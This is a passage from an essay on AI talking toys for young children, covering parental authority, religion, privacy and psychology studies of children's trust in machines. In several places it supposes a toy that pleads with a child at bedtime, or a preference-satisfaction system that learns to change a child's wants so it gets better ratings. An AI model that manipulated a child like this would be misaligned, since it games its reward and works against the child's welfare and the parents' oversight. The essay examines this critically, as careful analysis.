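### Whether childhood has goods of its own

If a good childhood were only good preparation for adult life, a toy should spend the time before bed on whatever would most help the child at thirty. The traditional view behind this idea, which Gheaus calls the deficiency view, is that being a child involves serious disadvantages, such as immature reasoning and dependence on others, and that childhood has no special goods that make up for them. Michael Slote, whom Gheaus cites as a defender of this view, wrote that childhood events affect how we view a whole life mainly through their supposed effects on the adult.

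Schapiro's *What is a child?* (1999) is often read in this light. Schapiro asks what could justify treating people as if their lives were not quite their own to lead, and answers that childhood is a predicament. According to PLATO's *What is a child*, a commentary from an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, she holds that children lack a settled perspective from which to govern themselves, and that they "try on" selves in play. On this account, adults must help children work their way out of the predicament. But Schapiro does not deny that childhood has special goods, and Gheaus warns against attributing the deficiency view to her.

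The philosopher Samantha Brennan tested whether childhood has value of its own by imagining a pill that instantly turns newborns into adults. On one version of the deficiency view, taking the pill would be rational even if it shortened the person's life by the length of childhood. On a weaker version, taking it would be rational only if it left the person's lifespan unchanged. Many people would refuse the pill in both cases, which suggests they think a life without a childhood is missing something.

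What it would be missing is less obvious. Gheaus points to young children's curiosity, quick learning and inventiveness, and cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik's explanation that their prefrontal cortex, which helps adults keep to a task, is still developing. Adults shut out whatever is irrelevant to what they are doing, and so they miss possibilities that a child would notice. If that is right, free time and unstructured play are worth more to a child than to an adult. (A toy that keeps bringing a wandering child back to the task would then interrupt something the child is unusually good at.)

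In an earlier chapter, *The ‘Intrinsic Goods of Childhood’ and the Just Society*, Gheaus (2015) is more doubtful that such goods belong only to children. She describes three versions of a snowy day when schools are closed. In the first, the children play outside while the adults struggle to work. In the second, the children stay indoors with homework that the school has emailed, and twenty years later they are slightly more prosperous than the children who played. In the third, the government declares a holiday, everyone takes a turn at clearing the roads, and the adults join in the snowball fights. The third version appeals to Gheaus because play is good for adults too. If only the first two were possible, she would still let the children play, because she thinks a good adulthood cannot make up for a miserable childhood.

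A talking toy makes the second world easier to bring about, since it can turn any idle half-hour into a vocabulary lesson. Gheaus observes that the state intervenes when parents never let a child sleep, but that people seldom even criticize parents who fill all of a child's free time with educational activities. Those who hold the deficiency view might call this excellent parenting. They could still object if free play turned out to be useful preparation for adulthood, so the two sides may often agree on what to do. They disagree when an extra hour of lessons would slightly benefit the adult the child will become but spoil the child's afternoon.

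Brennan asks the harder question of how much failure a child should experience to become a resilient adult. A child would enjoy playing with a toy that always let them win but would be poorly prepared for adult life, though never winning would spoil the game.

The view that childhood has goods of its own is more convincing, if only because even a child who will not live to grow up can have a better or worse year. A toy could respect this by leaving the child alone some of the time.

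### Why parents should instruct the system

In work on AI, a system's principal is the person on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it follows. A four-year-old cannot fill this role alone, and parents are the obvious people to help. They know the child and will bear many of the consequences if things go wrong. Parents also differ from one another, so a mistake that some of them make will not affect every child, whereas a company's mistake would reach every child who owned its AI toy.

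A child's relationship with their parents is also good for the child in itself. In *The Goods of Parenting*, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift set out to identify what it contributes to the well-being of parents and children. In other work, they call these contributions familial relationship goods, which include intimacy and the experience of loving authority. A toy that offered "five more minutes" after a father had announced bedtime would weaken that authority, even if the extra time did no harm.

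Parental power still has a downside for children. Gheaus describes an argument by Sarah Hannan and Patrick Tomlin that because children need guardians, they are more vulnerable to domination than adults. Even a happy child's good fortune is fragile, since it might have vanished if the parent had had a very bad day. Gheaus replies that removing the risk entirely would take so much public scrutiny that it would destroy the intimacy children need. This is a good reason to tolerate the power that comes with family life, but a much weaker reason to give parents new powers over their children. A toy that talks with a child for hours out of anyone's hearing could give parents such a power.

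### May parents pass on contested values?

Few people are likely to object when parents teach a child to share. Religion is a harder case, because reasonable adults disagree about it deeply. In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, Clayton (2013) argues that parents act illegitimately if they enrol a child in controversial religious practices.

The argument, which Matthew Clayton first developed at length in 2006, compares parents with the state. Many liberals think a government may not force citizens to live by a contested doctrine, even a true one, because it must be able to justify its power to all of them. Parents also exercise power over people who did not choose to be subject to it, and its effects can last for life. So Clayton thinks the same restriction applies to parents, and that it covers secular doctrines about the best way to live as well as religious ones.

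According to the publisher's description of Clayton (2025), in *Independence for Children*, young children are entitled to an upbringing guided by ideals and reasons that they can later accept in light of whatever religious or ethical values they come to hold. Nobody can know in advance what those values will be, so the safest reasons are ones that people of many faiths and none could share. Parents could appeal to health or fairness, but not to the will of God.

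Clayton's view implies that many conscientious parents act wrongly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* collects several replies. One is that families are not like states. Another, from David Archard, distinguishes deliberately enrolling a child in a doctrine from sharing a life with a child who then comes to hold it. If parents may live by their faith and families may live closely together, some children will absorb the faith without anyone planning it. Andrew Franklin-Hall argues that parents cannot teach a sense of justice without embedding it in some wider doctrine.

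Brighouse and Swift take a position between Clayton and the traditional view that parents may raise children as they like. In *Family Values* (2014), they argue that parents may share their own commitments with their children because hiding them would damage the relationship. A Muslim father who could never pray in front of his daughter, or tell her why he fasts, would have to hide a large part of himself from her. But parents may share their commitments only as far as the relationship needs it, and they have no separate right to make the child a believer. They must also make sure that she becomes able to think for herself.

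This seems the better account of the relationship between parents and children, because Clayton's rule is difficult to follow without making family life oddly guarded. But if parents are entitled to influence a child's values because they share a life with the child, they cannot simply transfer that entitlement to an AI toy.

### A toy that teaches the family's religion

Suppose a Catholic mother who works in the evenings asks a talking toy to teach her four-year-old son the family's faith. Clayton would object, as he would if she taught the boy herself. Brighouse and Swift would probably not object to her reading him a Bible story at bedtime, since mother and son would be sharing something she cares about. That reason may not apply when the toy tells the same story, because she is not in the room.

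The mother can fairly answer that if her son learns the story of Noah on Thursday, he can talk about it with her on Sunday, and the toy will have helped them share the faith. She could also play him a recording of the story, and hardly anyone would think she had to justify it.

Unlike a recording, the toy has to reply if the boy asks whether his grandfather's dog is in heaven. It could tell him that his mother believes in heaven and suggest that he ask her about the dog. Or it could assure him that the dog is there, praise him for believing it, and repeat the assurance whenever he doubted it. The second reply would use the toy's persistence and the boy's affection for it to settle a question that his mother may answer but a machine has no standing to decide.

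In *How to Think about Religious Schools* (2024), Clayton, Andrew Mason and Swift draw a similar line for schools. They disagree about some of the philosophy, but they agree on regulations that would forbid publicly funded religious schools to engage in directive teaching, which aims to impart religious beliefs. The regulations don't transfer directly to a toy that a mother buys for her own home, because taxpayers don't support it. But the distinction between helping a child take part in a religion and directing the child to believe it still applies. An atheist father likewise could not use the toy to teach his daughter that there is no God.

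The toy's careful reply isn't neutral, though. If it states plainly that the earth goes round the sun but says of God only that "your mum believes" in him, the boy may conclude that religion is something people merely believe. Some religious parents would rather the toy said nothing about God, and they should be able to choose that.

### A toy that reports what the child says

Suppose the mother asks the toy to send her whatever her son tells it in confidence. The nearest legal discussion is in *Gillick*, a British case from 1985. A mother objected to official advice that doctors could give contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent, and the House of Lords ruled against her. Lord Scarman wrote that the parental right yields when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to make up his or her own mind.

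A four-year-old is nowhere near that point, so *Gillick* gives the boy no claim to keep secrets from his mother. There are also good reasons for the toy not to keep them. Most parents would be alarmed if a stranger told their four-year-old "this is our secret". The boy might mention that a tooth hurts, or that an older child at nursery hits him, and his mother could help only if she knew.

How the toy obtained the secret matters more in this case. When the boy whispers that he hates his baby sister, he may think that only the toy can hear him. If he had known otherwise, he might have told his mother himself, told nobody, or sworn at the toy to see what happened. A system that invites secrets and passes them on without his knowledge takes advantage of his trust. He may discover this at seven, when his mother repeats something he never told her, and he could reasonably become more guarded with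 both her and the toy.

Gheaus reports that Brighouse and Swift value how children spontaneously confide in people they trust, which allows an intimacy that adults achieve with each other only by effort. A nightly transcript gives the mother the information without the intimacy, and it may also tempt her to stop asking the child.

She could instead have a toy that does not ask for secrets and that tells her son, in words he can follow, that his mother can find out what they talk about. She would get a general account of their conversations and hear promptly about anything dangerous. This would not fully protect him, since a four-year-old will forget the warning by the next evening. His wish for privacy would deserve more weight as he grew older and understood more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the proportionality reading of *Gillick*, in contrast to a reading in which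 the child's views begin to count only at a threshold.

Some children are in danger from the parent who would receive the report. If a girl tells the toy that her father hurts her, sending him the transcript could put her in greater danger.

### Company, parent or trustee

The company could make these decisions, leave them to the parent, or design the system to follow a trustee standard that binds both. A trustee holds power over something for another person's benefit and must answer for how they use that power. Under a trustee standard, parents and companies may instruct the system only in ways they could defend as for the child's sake.

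| Who decides | Teaching the family's religion | Reporting confidences |
|---|---|---|
| The company | One policy for all families, probably to avoid the subject | Whatever the company's privacy policy allows |
| The parent | Whatever the parent specifies, including correcting doubts | Full transcripts, in secret if the parent wishes |
| A trustee standard | Stories and customs, with questions of belief referred to the family | General accounts and warnings of danger, with the child told |

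A company would have no standing to decide what is good for a child. It did not raise the child, parents cannot vote it out, and it may profit if the child talks longer or confides more. The company does already make many decisions, since somebody has to choose the toy's voice, its default settings and which requests it refuses. Refusing a request also doesn't impose a religion on anyone, just as a bookshop doesn't impose one by not stocking catechisms. This is a fair defence of refusals, but it does not justify a company in choosing what to encourage in the child, which it would have to do in most conversations if parents had no say.

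Leaving everything to the parent would avoid that problem, but it would be worse for the child. A mother who wants to make her son devout is normally limited by her own tiredness and his grandmother's doubts, whereas a toy could correct him every evening for years. One argument for parental control is that parents already hire tutors and choose schools, and that the law deals with those who abuse their children. But a tutor can refuse an instruction that seems cruel, and can tell someone. A toy that must do whatever the parent says removes this protection, which children have when people help to raise them.

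One objection to the trustee standard is that it doesn't settle what is good for a child. People disagree about this, and the legal standard of a child's best interests has drawn the same complaint. John Rawls suggested asking what the child would choose as an adult, but this has the same difficulty as relying on later endorsement. Another option is to imagine the present child with adult powers of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requires removing the child's childish beliefs and wants, which may leave nothing definite to make the choice. In practice, the company would decide what counts as good for the child, because it would write the standard into its software.

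The best reply is that trustees can have strict duties even when nobody agrees on the best outcome. People who manage an orphan's inheritance can disagree about which shares to buy, but they must not sell the orphan their own shares at a high price or hide the accounts. A trustee standard for a toy could likewise forbid the company to cultivate the child's attachment for profit, and forbid the parent to use the toy to deceive the child or punish doubts. Nobody would have to decide whether a Catholic childhood is better than a secular one to apply these rules. Parents would still decide most things within these limits, but they would have to consider the child's objections. If a boy kept refusing to say his prayers with the toy, his mother would have a reason to stop asking it to lead them.

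This reply works only if someone other than the company can inspect what the toy does and enforce the standard. It also leaves some disputes unresolved. For example, a mother might sincerely believe that doubt endangers her son's soul and that correcting it is for his sake. If she wants the toy to correct his doubt, the trustee standard overrides her wishes based on a view of childhood that she does not share.

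## Whether young children's beliefs and choices follow what a machine says

If a talking toy can easily change what children want, a system built to satisfy those wants may do so by changing them first, as in the bedtime example. The toy's designer could satisfy a child's preferences without worrying about where they came from, and the simplest of the four views would be nearly safe, if the toy had no power to change them. This is the first point on which the views differ, and it depends on facts that psychologists can test.

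A machine could affect a child's beliefs (about why fish can breathe underwater, for example), momentary choices about what to say or do while the machine is there, or lasting preferences that the child still has weeks after the machine is put away. Researchers have tested effects on beliefs fairly often, on momentary choices less often, and on lasting preferences hardly at all.

### Agreeing with robots, and scolding a doll

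In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but each student sat with a group of actors who had agreed to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The students went along with the actors on about a third of those rounds.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with three humanoid robots, each 58 cm tall. They first tested 60 adults, a third of them alone, a third with human actors and a third with the robots. The human actors made the adults less accurate, but the robots did not. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children did worse with the robots, but only on the rounds where the robots were wrong, and 74% of their mistakes on those rounds matched the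 robots' answer. According to the University of Plymouth, the children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots.

The robots influenced the children, but the children still gave the right answer most of the time. The experiment shows what children will say in front of robots, which may differ from what they believe. Asch found that people who wrote their answers down in private tended to resist the group. Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello reported in 2011 that 4-year-olds also went along with other children's wrong answers more often in public than in private.

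The study had no group of children who sat with human actors, so its results don't show whether the robots were more or less persuasive than classmates would have been. The experimenter also treated the robots as fellow participants, and some children may have been deferring to him. Vollmer and colleagues left out children under 7 because they might not have understood the task.

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) did include younger children. It used My Friend Cayla, a talking doll then on sale that looked and sounded like a toddler. A researcher operated the doll from another room. Forty children aged 4 to 10 watched five short videos and said whether the behavior each described was OK. Two videos were about moral matters, teasing and hitting, and three were about conventions, such as standing up during story time. The children then answered again, 14 of them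 alone, 14 after hearing an adult call everything OK, and 12 after hearing the doll do the same.

The typical child with the adult changed two fifths of the answers that could change from "not OK" to "OK", and the typical child with the doll changed one fifth. Both groups changed significantly more answers than the children who were alone, though the difference for the doll group only just reached significance. Williams and colleagues concluded that the doll influenced the children's moral judgements but not their judgements about conventions.

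The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. With the doll, the typical child changed a third of the answers about conventions and none of the answers about hitting and teasing. The moral result was statistically significant because some children with the doll changed their moral answers, while children alone almost never did. With 12 children and several tests, this is weak evidence that a doll affects moral judgments more than judgments about conventions. Some of the children may also have been testing the doll. When it said teasing was OK, one boy stared at it and answered "not OK", but he agreed with it on the next three questions.

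In the second part of the experiment, the doll did not appear to influence the children. A researcher gave each of 31 children a box, asked them not to look inside, and left for five minutes. Some children waited alone. Others waited with the adult or the doll, who encouraged them once a minute to open the box and ended with a direct request. Eight children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children who were alone. Several told the doll off. One said, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," and moved the box out of the doll's reach.

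This result is encouraging, but it may depend on the doll's character. The children treated Cayla as a younger child who didn't know the rules, and Williams and colleagues expect a machine with an adult's voice to have more influence. They also expect influence to grow with the time a child spends with the machine, and these children had only played a game of noughts and crosses with the doll. Children may also confide in a machine even if they won't break a rule for it. Williams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cindy Bethel and colleagues in which children were as ready to tell a secret to a robot as to an adult, and needed about as much prompting.

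### Which questions children take to a machine

Researchers often study trust by giving a child two sources of information and seeing which one the child asks or believes. In many of these studies, one source has already named familiar objects correctly and the other has named them incorrectly.

Children's use of a source's past accuracy seems to change between the ages of 3 and 5. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), 3-year-olds noticed which source was accurate but hesitated to follow a competent robot over an incompetent person, while 5-year-olds followed the accurate robot. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports a similar result from Singapore, where the younger children in a group aged 3 to 5 were more likely to accept new information from a person than from a robot, even when both had been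 wrong before. Rebecca Stower and colleagues found that children trusted a robot over a human, but PsyPost notes that the children watched videos online and may have been attracted by the robot's novelty.

Three-year-olds are somewhat protected from a machine's influence because they prefer people, and 5-year-olds because they pay attention to accuracy. But paying attention to accuracy helps only with claims that a child can check. It can help a 5-year-old when a robot calls a ball a shoe, but not when the robot says "Stay and play with me," because a request isn't true or false.

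Voice assistants do better than robots in these comparisons, at least for science. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, ran two experiments over video calls with 310 American children aged 4 to 6. Each child chose whether to ask a person or the voice assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google Home) about matters such as why it rains. The person was "a child like you" in the first experiment and a teacher in the second. An experimenter then read out an explanation from each source, and the child said which one they liked. For half of the children, the assistant's explanations were sound and the person's were circular, and for the other half this was reversed. The circular explanation of how fish breathe, for example, was that they breathe under the water and do not live on land.

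More children chose the assistant than chance would predict, both when deciding whom to ask and whose explanation they liked. They preferred it even to the teacher, though 6-year-olds were more likely than 4-year-olds to choose the teacher. Most children rated the assistant's explanations as good even when they were circular, but rated the teacher's as good only when they were sound. Haber and colleagues suggest that children may treat assistants as tools, and so not judge their explanations as they would a person's.

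Explanation quality had some effect. In the second experiment, children who mostly sided with the assistant were more likely to do so when its explanations were sound. When the teacher's explanations were sound instead, the children were evenly split on who was better at answering science questions. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because the child knew the device from real life but saw only a picture of an unnamed teacher. A 4-year-old might choose differently between Alexa and a teacher who was in the room.

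Children can prefer to ask a machine without being more inclined to believe it. Haber and colleagues mention a smaller study of about 30 children aged 5 and 6, who preferred to ask an Amazon Echo about obscure animals but were no more likely to accept its answers than a person's.

Children also learn that machines are better for some questions than for others. The psychologists Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch have studied when they learn this. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021) compared children aged 4 and 5 with children aged 7 and 8, using a voice assistant that none of them knew. The older children trusted it about science and culture. The younger ones trusted it even for personal information about the researcher, which it had no obvious way of getting, and they thought it was more like a human than the older children did. By about 7, children recognise that a person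 is a better source than a smart speaker for personal facts.

For a child-facing system, the younger children's mistaken belief that a device knows personal things about people matters more than any mistake about fish. A 4-year-old who believes this may also believe the device when it says that his sister doesn't want to play with him. This is an extrapolation, because the children in the study were judging what the device knew about a stranger.

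Older children still prefer people for some subjects. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would consult about their own health. Almost all (98%) chose a doctor over a chatbot, but only 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot. The question was hypothetical, and children who are actually ill might choose differently.

Children often ask voice assistants about unicorns, Father Christmas and the tooth fairy, according to research by Silvia Lovato described in MIT Technology Review. Companies often program the assistants to reply that they don't know, which makes them seem less trustworthy to children. A toy that runs on a language model can answer almost any question fluently, so children may lose this reason for doubt. They would keep it if designers had the toy say "I don't know" whenever that was true.

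Most of these findings depend on what children say about trust. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust with surveys or yes-or-no judgements, and that most of the scales were designed for adults. What children say can also differ from what they do. A boy in the doll experiment never agreed with Cayla and often scolded her, but afterwards said she always told the truth, because "She is a very nice doll."

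### What children learn from a machine that asks questions

The best evidence that machines can change young children's beliefs comes from trials designed to help children learn. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) reports a trial with 117 children aged 3 to 6 at five American childcare centres. Each child looked at a picture book while an adult or a Google Home Mini speaker told the story. In half the sessions, the storyteller also asked nine questions and responded to the child's answers.

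Children who were asked questions scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test of story comprehension, and the benefit was about the same whether the adult or the speaker asked them. But the adult had to follow the speaker's script word for word, so the trial doesn't show that a speaker is as good as a parent who can stop to talk about a related family memory.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same four-way design with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing (*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*). Their chatbot also supported the children about as well as a human partner did, but the children whose comprehension improved were those who started with stronger language skills.

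Characters in children's television shows have long asked viewers a question, paused, and then said "Great!" whatever the viewer said. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues tested whether a real response works better by making new versions of *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science cartoon from the American public broadcaster PBS. The trial included more than 200 children aged 4 to 7, according to Tech & Learning's *AI-Generated Characters Help Students Learn From TV, According to Harvard-Led Research*. One group watched the ordinary episodes. In the second group's version, Elinor asked questions, waited for a fixed time and gave a stock reply. In the third group's version, AI let her respond to what the child had said.

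The third group did best on a science test afterwards. They also said more to Elinor than the second group did, and gave better answers. *Elinor's Talking to Me!* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier trial in which children who watched a conversational version of one episode also did better on an immediate test than those who watched the broadcast version.

Even the timing of a character's replies can affect how often children answer it. In a 2017 experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, Mickey Mouse asked children questions in a cartoon and praised them after ten seconds, whatever they did. Children answered 35% of his questions. When an experimenter secretly triggered the praise as soon as each child finished speaking, they answered 73%.

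These results are encouraging for people who want to use machines to teach. They also show that a machine engages young children better when it asks questions, listens and replies, and a talking toy could do all three to keep a child from going to bed. The trials taught children true things about science or harmless things about bears, so they don't show how readily children would accept something false from the same machine. The experiments on accuracy suggest that children would reject some false claims.

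The speaker in the bear trial claimed to share each child's favourite colour. It began by asking what the colour was, and if a child said red, it replied that its favourite was red too. The researchers included this exchange to build rapport, and the adult readers had the same exchange with children. Nobody measured whether it made children like the speaker more or think better of the colour they had named.

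### A word that children took home

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether children would use a speech habit learned from a machine when talking to a person. A cartoon character on a tablet told 22 children aged 5 to 10 that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that they could say "bungo" to speed it up. A hidden researcher supplied the character's words. All the children learned to use the word, and 14 used it without a reminder the first time the character slowed down.

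The children then talked with a second character, with a parent, and with a researcher they had not met. Each of them sometimes spoke more slowly without mentioning the word. Parents repeated this at home within a day.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
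| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children used the word as a plain command with the characters. Most turned it into a joke with their parents, and several families described it as a shared joke. When the researcher spoke very slowly, most children waited politely for each sentence to end. They had evidently learned more than a reflex, because they judged who it was appropriate to use the word with. Six children also said their parent was acting like a robot.

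This is somewhat reassuring for parents who worry that a child who orders Alexa around will start treating people the same way. But the study consisted of a single short session with a nonsense word, and each parent had deliberately copied the fault that the word was meant to fix. It also had no group that learned the word from a person. A habit that a child practised every evening for a year, such as giving in whenever somebody pleads, might spread further than "bungo" did, or it might appear only when the child is with the toy.

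### Brands, characters and what tastes better

None of the experiments so far measured what children want. The closest evidence comes from food research, in which psychologists offer children two identical snacks in different packaging.

In *Effects of Fast Food Branding on Young Children's Taste Preferences* (2007), Thomas Robinson and colleagues had 63 children aged 3 to 5 taste five pairs of identical foods, with one item in each pair in McDonald's packaging and the other in plain packaging. The children said whether the two tasted the same or one was better. For four of the five foods, they preferred the McDonald's version. With chips, 77% preferred the branded ones and 13% the plain ones. Even with carrots, which McDonald's did not sell at the time, the figures were 54% and 23%. The effect was larger among children who ate at McDonald's more often or had more television sets at home.

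Cartoon characters have a similar effect. In *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences* (2010), Christina Roberto and colleagues gave 40 children aged 4 to 6 pairs of identical crackers, fruit gummies and carrots. One packet in each pair had a sticker of Scooby-Doo, Dora the Explorer or Shrek. Children tended to say the food with the character tasted better, and most chose it as a snack, though the effect was weaker for carrots. Matthew Lapierre and colleagues (2011) had 80 children of the same ages taste a cereal from a box with or without cartoon penguins. Children who saw the penguins liked the cereal more. The penguins made the most difference when the researchers called the cereal "Sugar Bits", which children liked less than "Healthy Bits" when the box had no penguins.

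The experiments measured children's immediate judgements and choices. A girl who says that the Shrek crackers taste better may enjoy them more, or she may be telling the researcher which packet she likes. Neither result shows that she will ask for those crackers next month. But the experiments do show that a silent character can change a young child's stated preferences, even when the child gains nothing from the change.

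It is hard to say how far these findings would transfer to a character that converses. Shrek was already famous from films, and the children had known McDonald's and the cartoon characters for years. Robinson's results suggest that this familiarity mattered, and a child would not have it with a new toy. Unlike a sticker, a talking toy might also lose a child's goodwill by saying something annoying, as Cayla did.

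Other differences would probably make a conversing character more influential. The child could become familiar with it by talking to it, and it could remember that the child likes dinosaurs. It could mention a snack when the child was hungry, ask why the child had said no, and try again the next day. The Elinor and Mickey experiments show that children engage more with characters that respond to them, though the experiments measured learning and talking, not liking. A direct test would be better evidence than my guess, and it would be easy to design. Researchers could have a talking character praise one of two identical crackers, and compare the result with the effect of a silent picture of the same character.

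### What language models have changed

Nearly all of these machines followed a script or were operated by a person. Cayla had five fixed prompts and could not answer a child who said they had been told to wait. A doll with a language model could reply that the researcher wouldn't mind, or offer to keep it a secret. The children's resistance to Cayla may therefore be weak evidence of how they would respond to a current AI toy.

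A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 have used language models with children. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) is the most similar to the older reading trials.

In that trial, 67 children aged 5 to 8 who were learning English as a foreign language read an e-book either with a parent or with a language model that asked them questions. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* reports that the children who read with the model understood the story better. The two groups learned words and retold the story about equally well, both straight away and in later tests. Children looked at the book more when they read with the model, but showed more feeling and talked more about the story when they read with a parent.

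In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each child told one story with Fluffo, one with a parent, and one with both, for up to ten minutes each. When questioned afterwards, the children attributed fewer human qualities to Fluffo than to their parents, but many said it could see, hear, understand and learn. Children who saw Fluffo as more human did not take more turns in the conversation.

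The researchers also measured activity at the front of the brain in 18 of the children. Those who believed more strongly that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity in a region involved in working out what others are thinking, but only when they were alone with it, and they had less with a parent there. Children with more activity in this region when alone with Fluffo tended to say at the end that they felt more scared. Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent's presence may help some children make sense of the chatbot. This is plausible, but the sample was tiny and the session with both Fluffo and a parent always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new.

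Children can know that a machine isn't alive and still fail to recognise what it produces. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a series of short texts and pictures, half from a "SmartBot" and half from a human teacher. The children identified the source correctly 49% of the time, no better than guessing, although 95% of them knew that the SmartBot was not alive. Adults were correct 59% of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse, but this correlation doesn't show that the technology was the cause.

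Language models have removed the need for a script or a hidden operator, and the one reading trial suggests that children learn from them at least as well as from scripted machines. None of these three experiments tried to change what a child wanted. In Kim's experiment, a researcher checked every reply before Fluffo spoke it. This was a sensible precaution with 5-year-olds, but it made the conversations safer than those a child might have with a toy at home.

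### Lasting preferences

Hardly anything is known about whether a machine that talks with a young child can permanently change what the child wants. Most of these experiments were over within an hour or so. The follow-up to "bungo" came within a day, and the later tests in the e-book trial measured learning rather than wants. No experiment described here checked whether children's wants had changed weeks after the machine was taken away.

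This gap weakens only part of the case against preference satisfaction. If a child's attachment wore off every morning, pleading at bedtime would not raise the total for a toy that adds up each day's scores. But under the final-reward objective, a system learns from ratings given just after the plea, so a momentary influence is enough. The experiments with robots and food packaging show that young children can be influenced in that way.

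A defender of preference satisfaction can fairly reply that the influence was patchy. Most children resisted the robots on most rounds, and nearly all ignored the doll's advice about the box. A company could also wait until the next day to ask for ratings. This would help if the effects fade overnight, but nobody has tested whether they do.

Researchers could test this without a toy that pleads. They could randomly assign families to receive either a toy that talks enthusiastically about beetles or the same toy without the beetle talk. After three months they could collect the toys, wait a few weeks, and let each child choose between a book about beetles and one about something else. If half of the children would normally choose the beetle book and the toy raised this to 60%, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 400 children in each group, compared with the 12 children who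 had the doll in the doll experiment.

Even a trial of that size could miss a strong effect on a small minority. If the toy affected only 2% of children, about eight in the group would be affected, and researchers would have to look for them individually and follow them for longer.

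## What repeated use does to play, talk and attachment

A talking toy could change a child's life without changing the child's beliefs or wants, because it takes time from other activities. How a toy changes a child's day is the second factual question on which the four views disagree. Optimists expect it to add to the day by answering questions, giving practice with words and inventing stories. Critics expect it to displace the things through which young children develop, chiefly talk with carers, play with other children, and time when nobody tells them what to do.

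A defender of preference satisfaction can count an hour of play in a toy's favour if children put the toy down when they have had enough. That argument is weaker if the toy makes leaving difficult, because the manufacturer has then partly decided how long they play.

### Gabbo at the children's centre

The closest study of young children with an AI toy is AI in the Early Years, a year-long project by the developmental psychologists Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson at the University of Cambridge, who published their report in March 2026. The Childhood Trust, a London charity that works on child poverty, commissioned it. According to the University of Cambridge's *New project aims to understand how AI smart toys affect disadvantage* (2025), the researchers concentrated on disadvantaged families to learn whether the toys would widen or help close the gap between these children and others.

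*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found very little earlier research. A search of four databases returned 346 results, of which seven were eligible studies of toys for children aged five and under. Those seven dealt mainly with toy design, users' experience and teaching children about AI, and contained almost nothing on development, mental health or privacy. Spichak adds that all seven appeared between 2019 and 2022, and that only one of the toys, a reading robot called Luka, is on sale.

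The researchers next surveyed people who work with young children (39, according to AcademicJobs), then held focus groups and a workshop with 19 leaders of children's charities. In the survey, 69% said their sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which covers this part of the project, reports that participants could imagine the toys helping with language and communication but thought friendship was an inappropriate role for them. They also worried that any benefits would go only to families who could pay.

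For the observations, the researchers filmed 14 children aged 3 to 5 at London children's centres as they played with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio. Each session lasted 6 to 15 minutes. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the child and a parent, and had the child draw to help the conversation along.

Pretend play mostly failed. When a three-year-old held out an imaginary present, the toy Gabbo replied "I can't open the present" and changed the subject, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. Gabbo also ended a bedtime game by saying it did not sleep. Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, describes one game that worked. Gabbo suggested a rocket countdown and said "three", the child said "two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!"

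Goodacre suspects that the countdown worked because the toy had proposed it. She said in WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026) that two children who pretend together have to negotiate what the game will be, and sometimes they argue. With Gabbo, the child could join a game the toy proposed but had trouble getting the toy to join hers. If that pattern held over months, the child would get much more practice at following games than at starting them.

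Ordinary conversation was awkward too. Gabbo's microphone did not pick up speech while the toy was talking, so it missed answers that came quickly, and the toy often interrupted when a child paused for a second. This disrupted a counting game. Some children carried on, but several became visibly frustrated. The toy also could not reliably tell a parent's voice from a child's, which made it almost impossible for parent, child and toy to play together. Goodacre considers this a serious fault because children of this age usually want to bring other people into their games.

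The toy handled feelings worst. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." A five-year-old who told Gabbo "I love you" got a reminder to keep to "the guidelines provided". Children still hugged and kissed the toy, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek together. Goodacre acknowledges that this may only reflect their vivid imaginations. She worries that a child may take a worry to the toy instead of to an adult and get comfort from neither. The sessions could not test this because a parent was close by.

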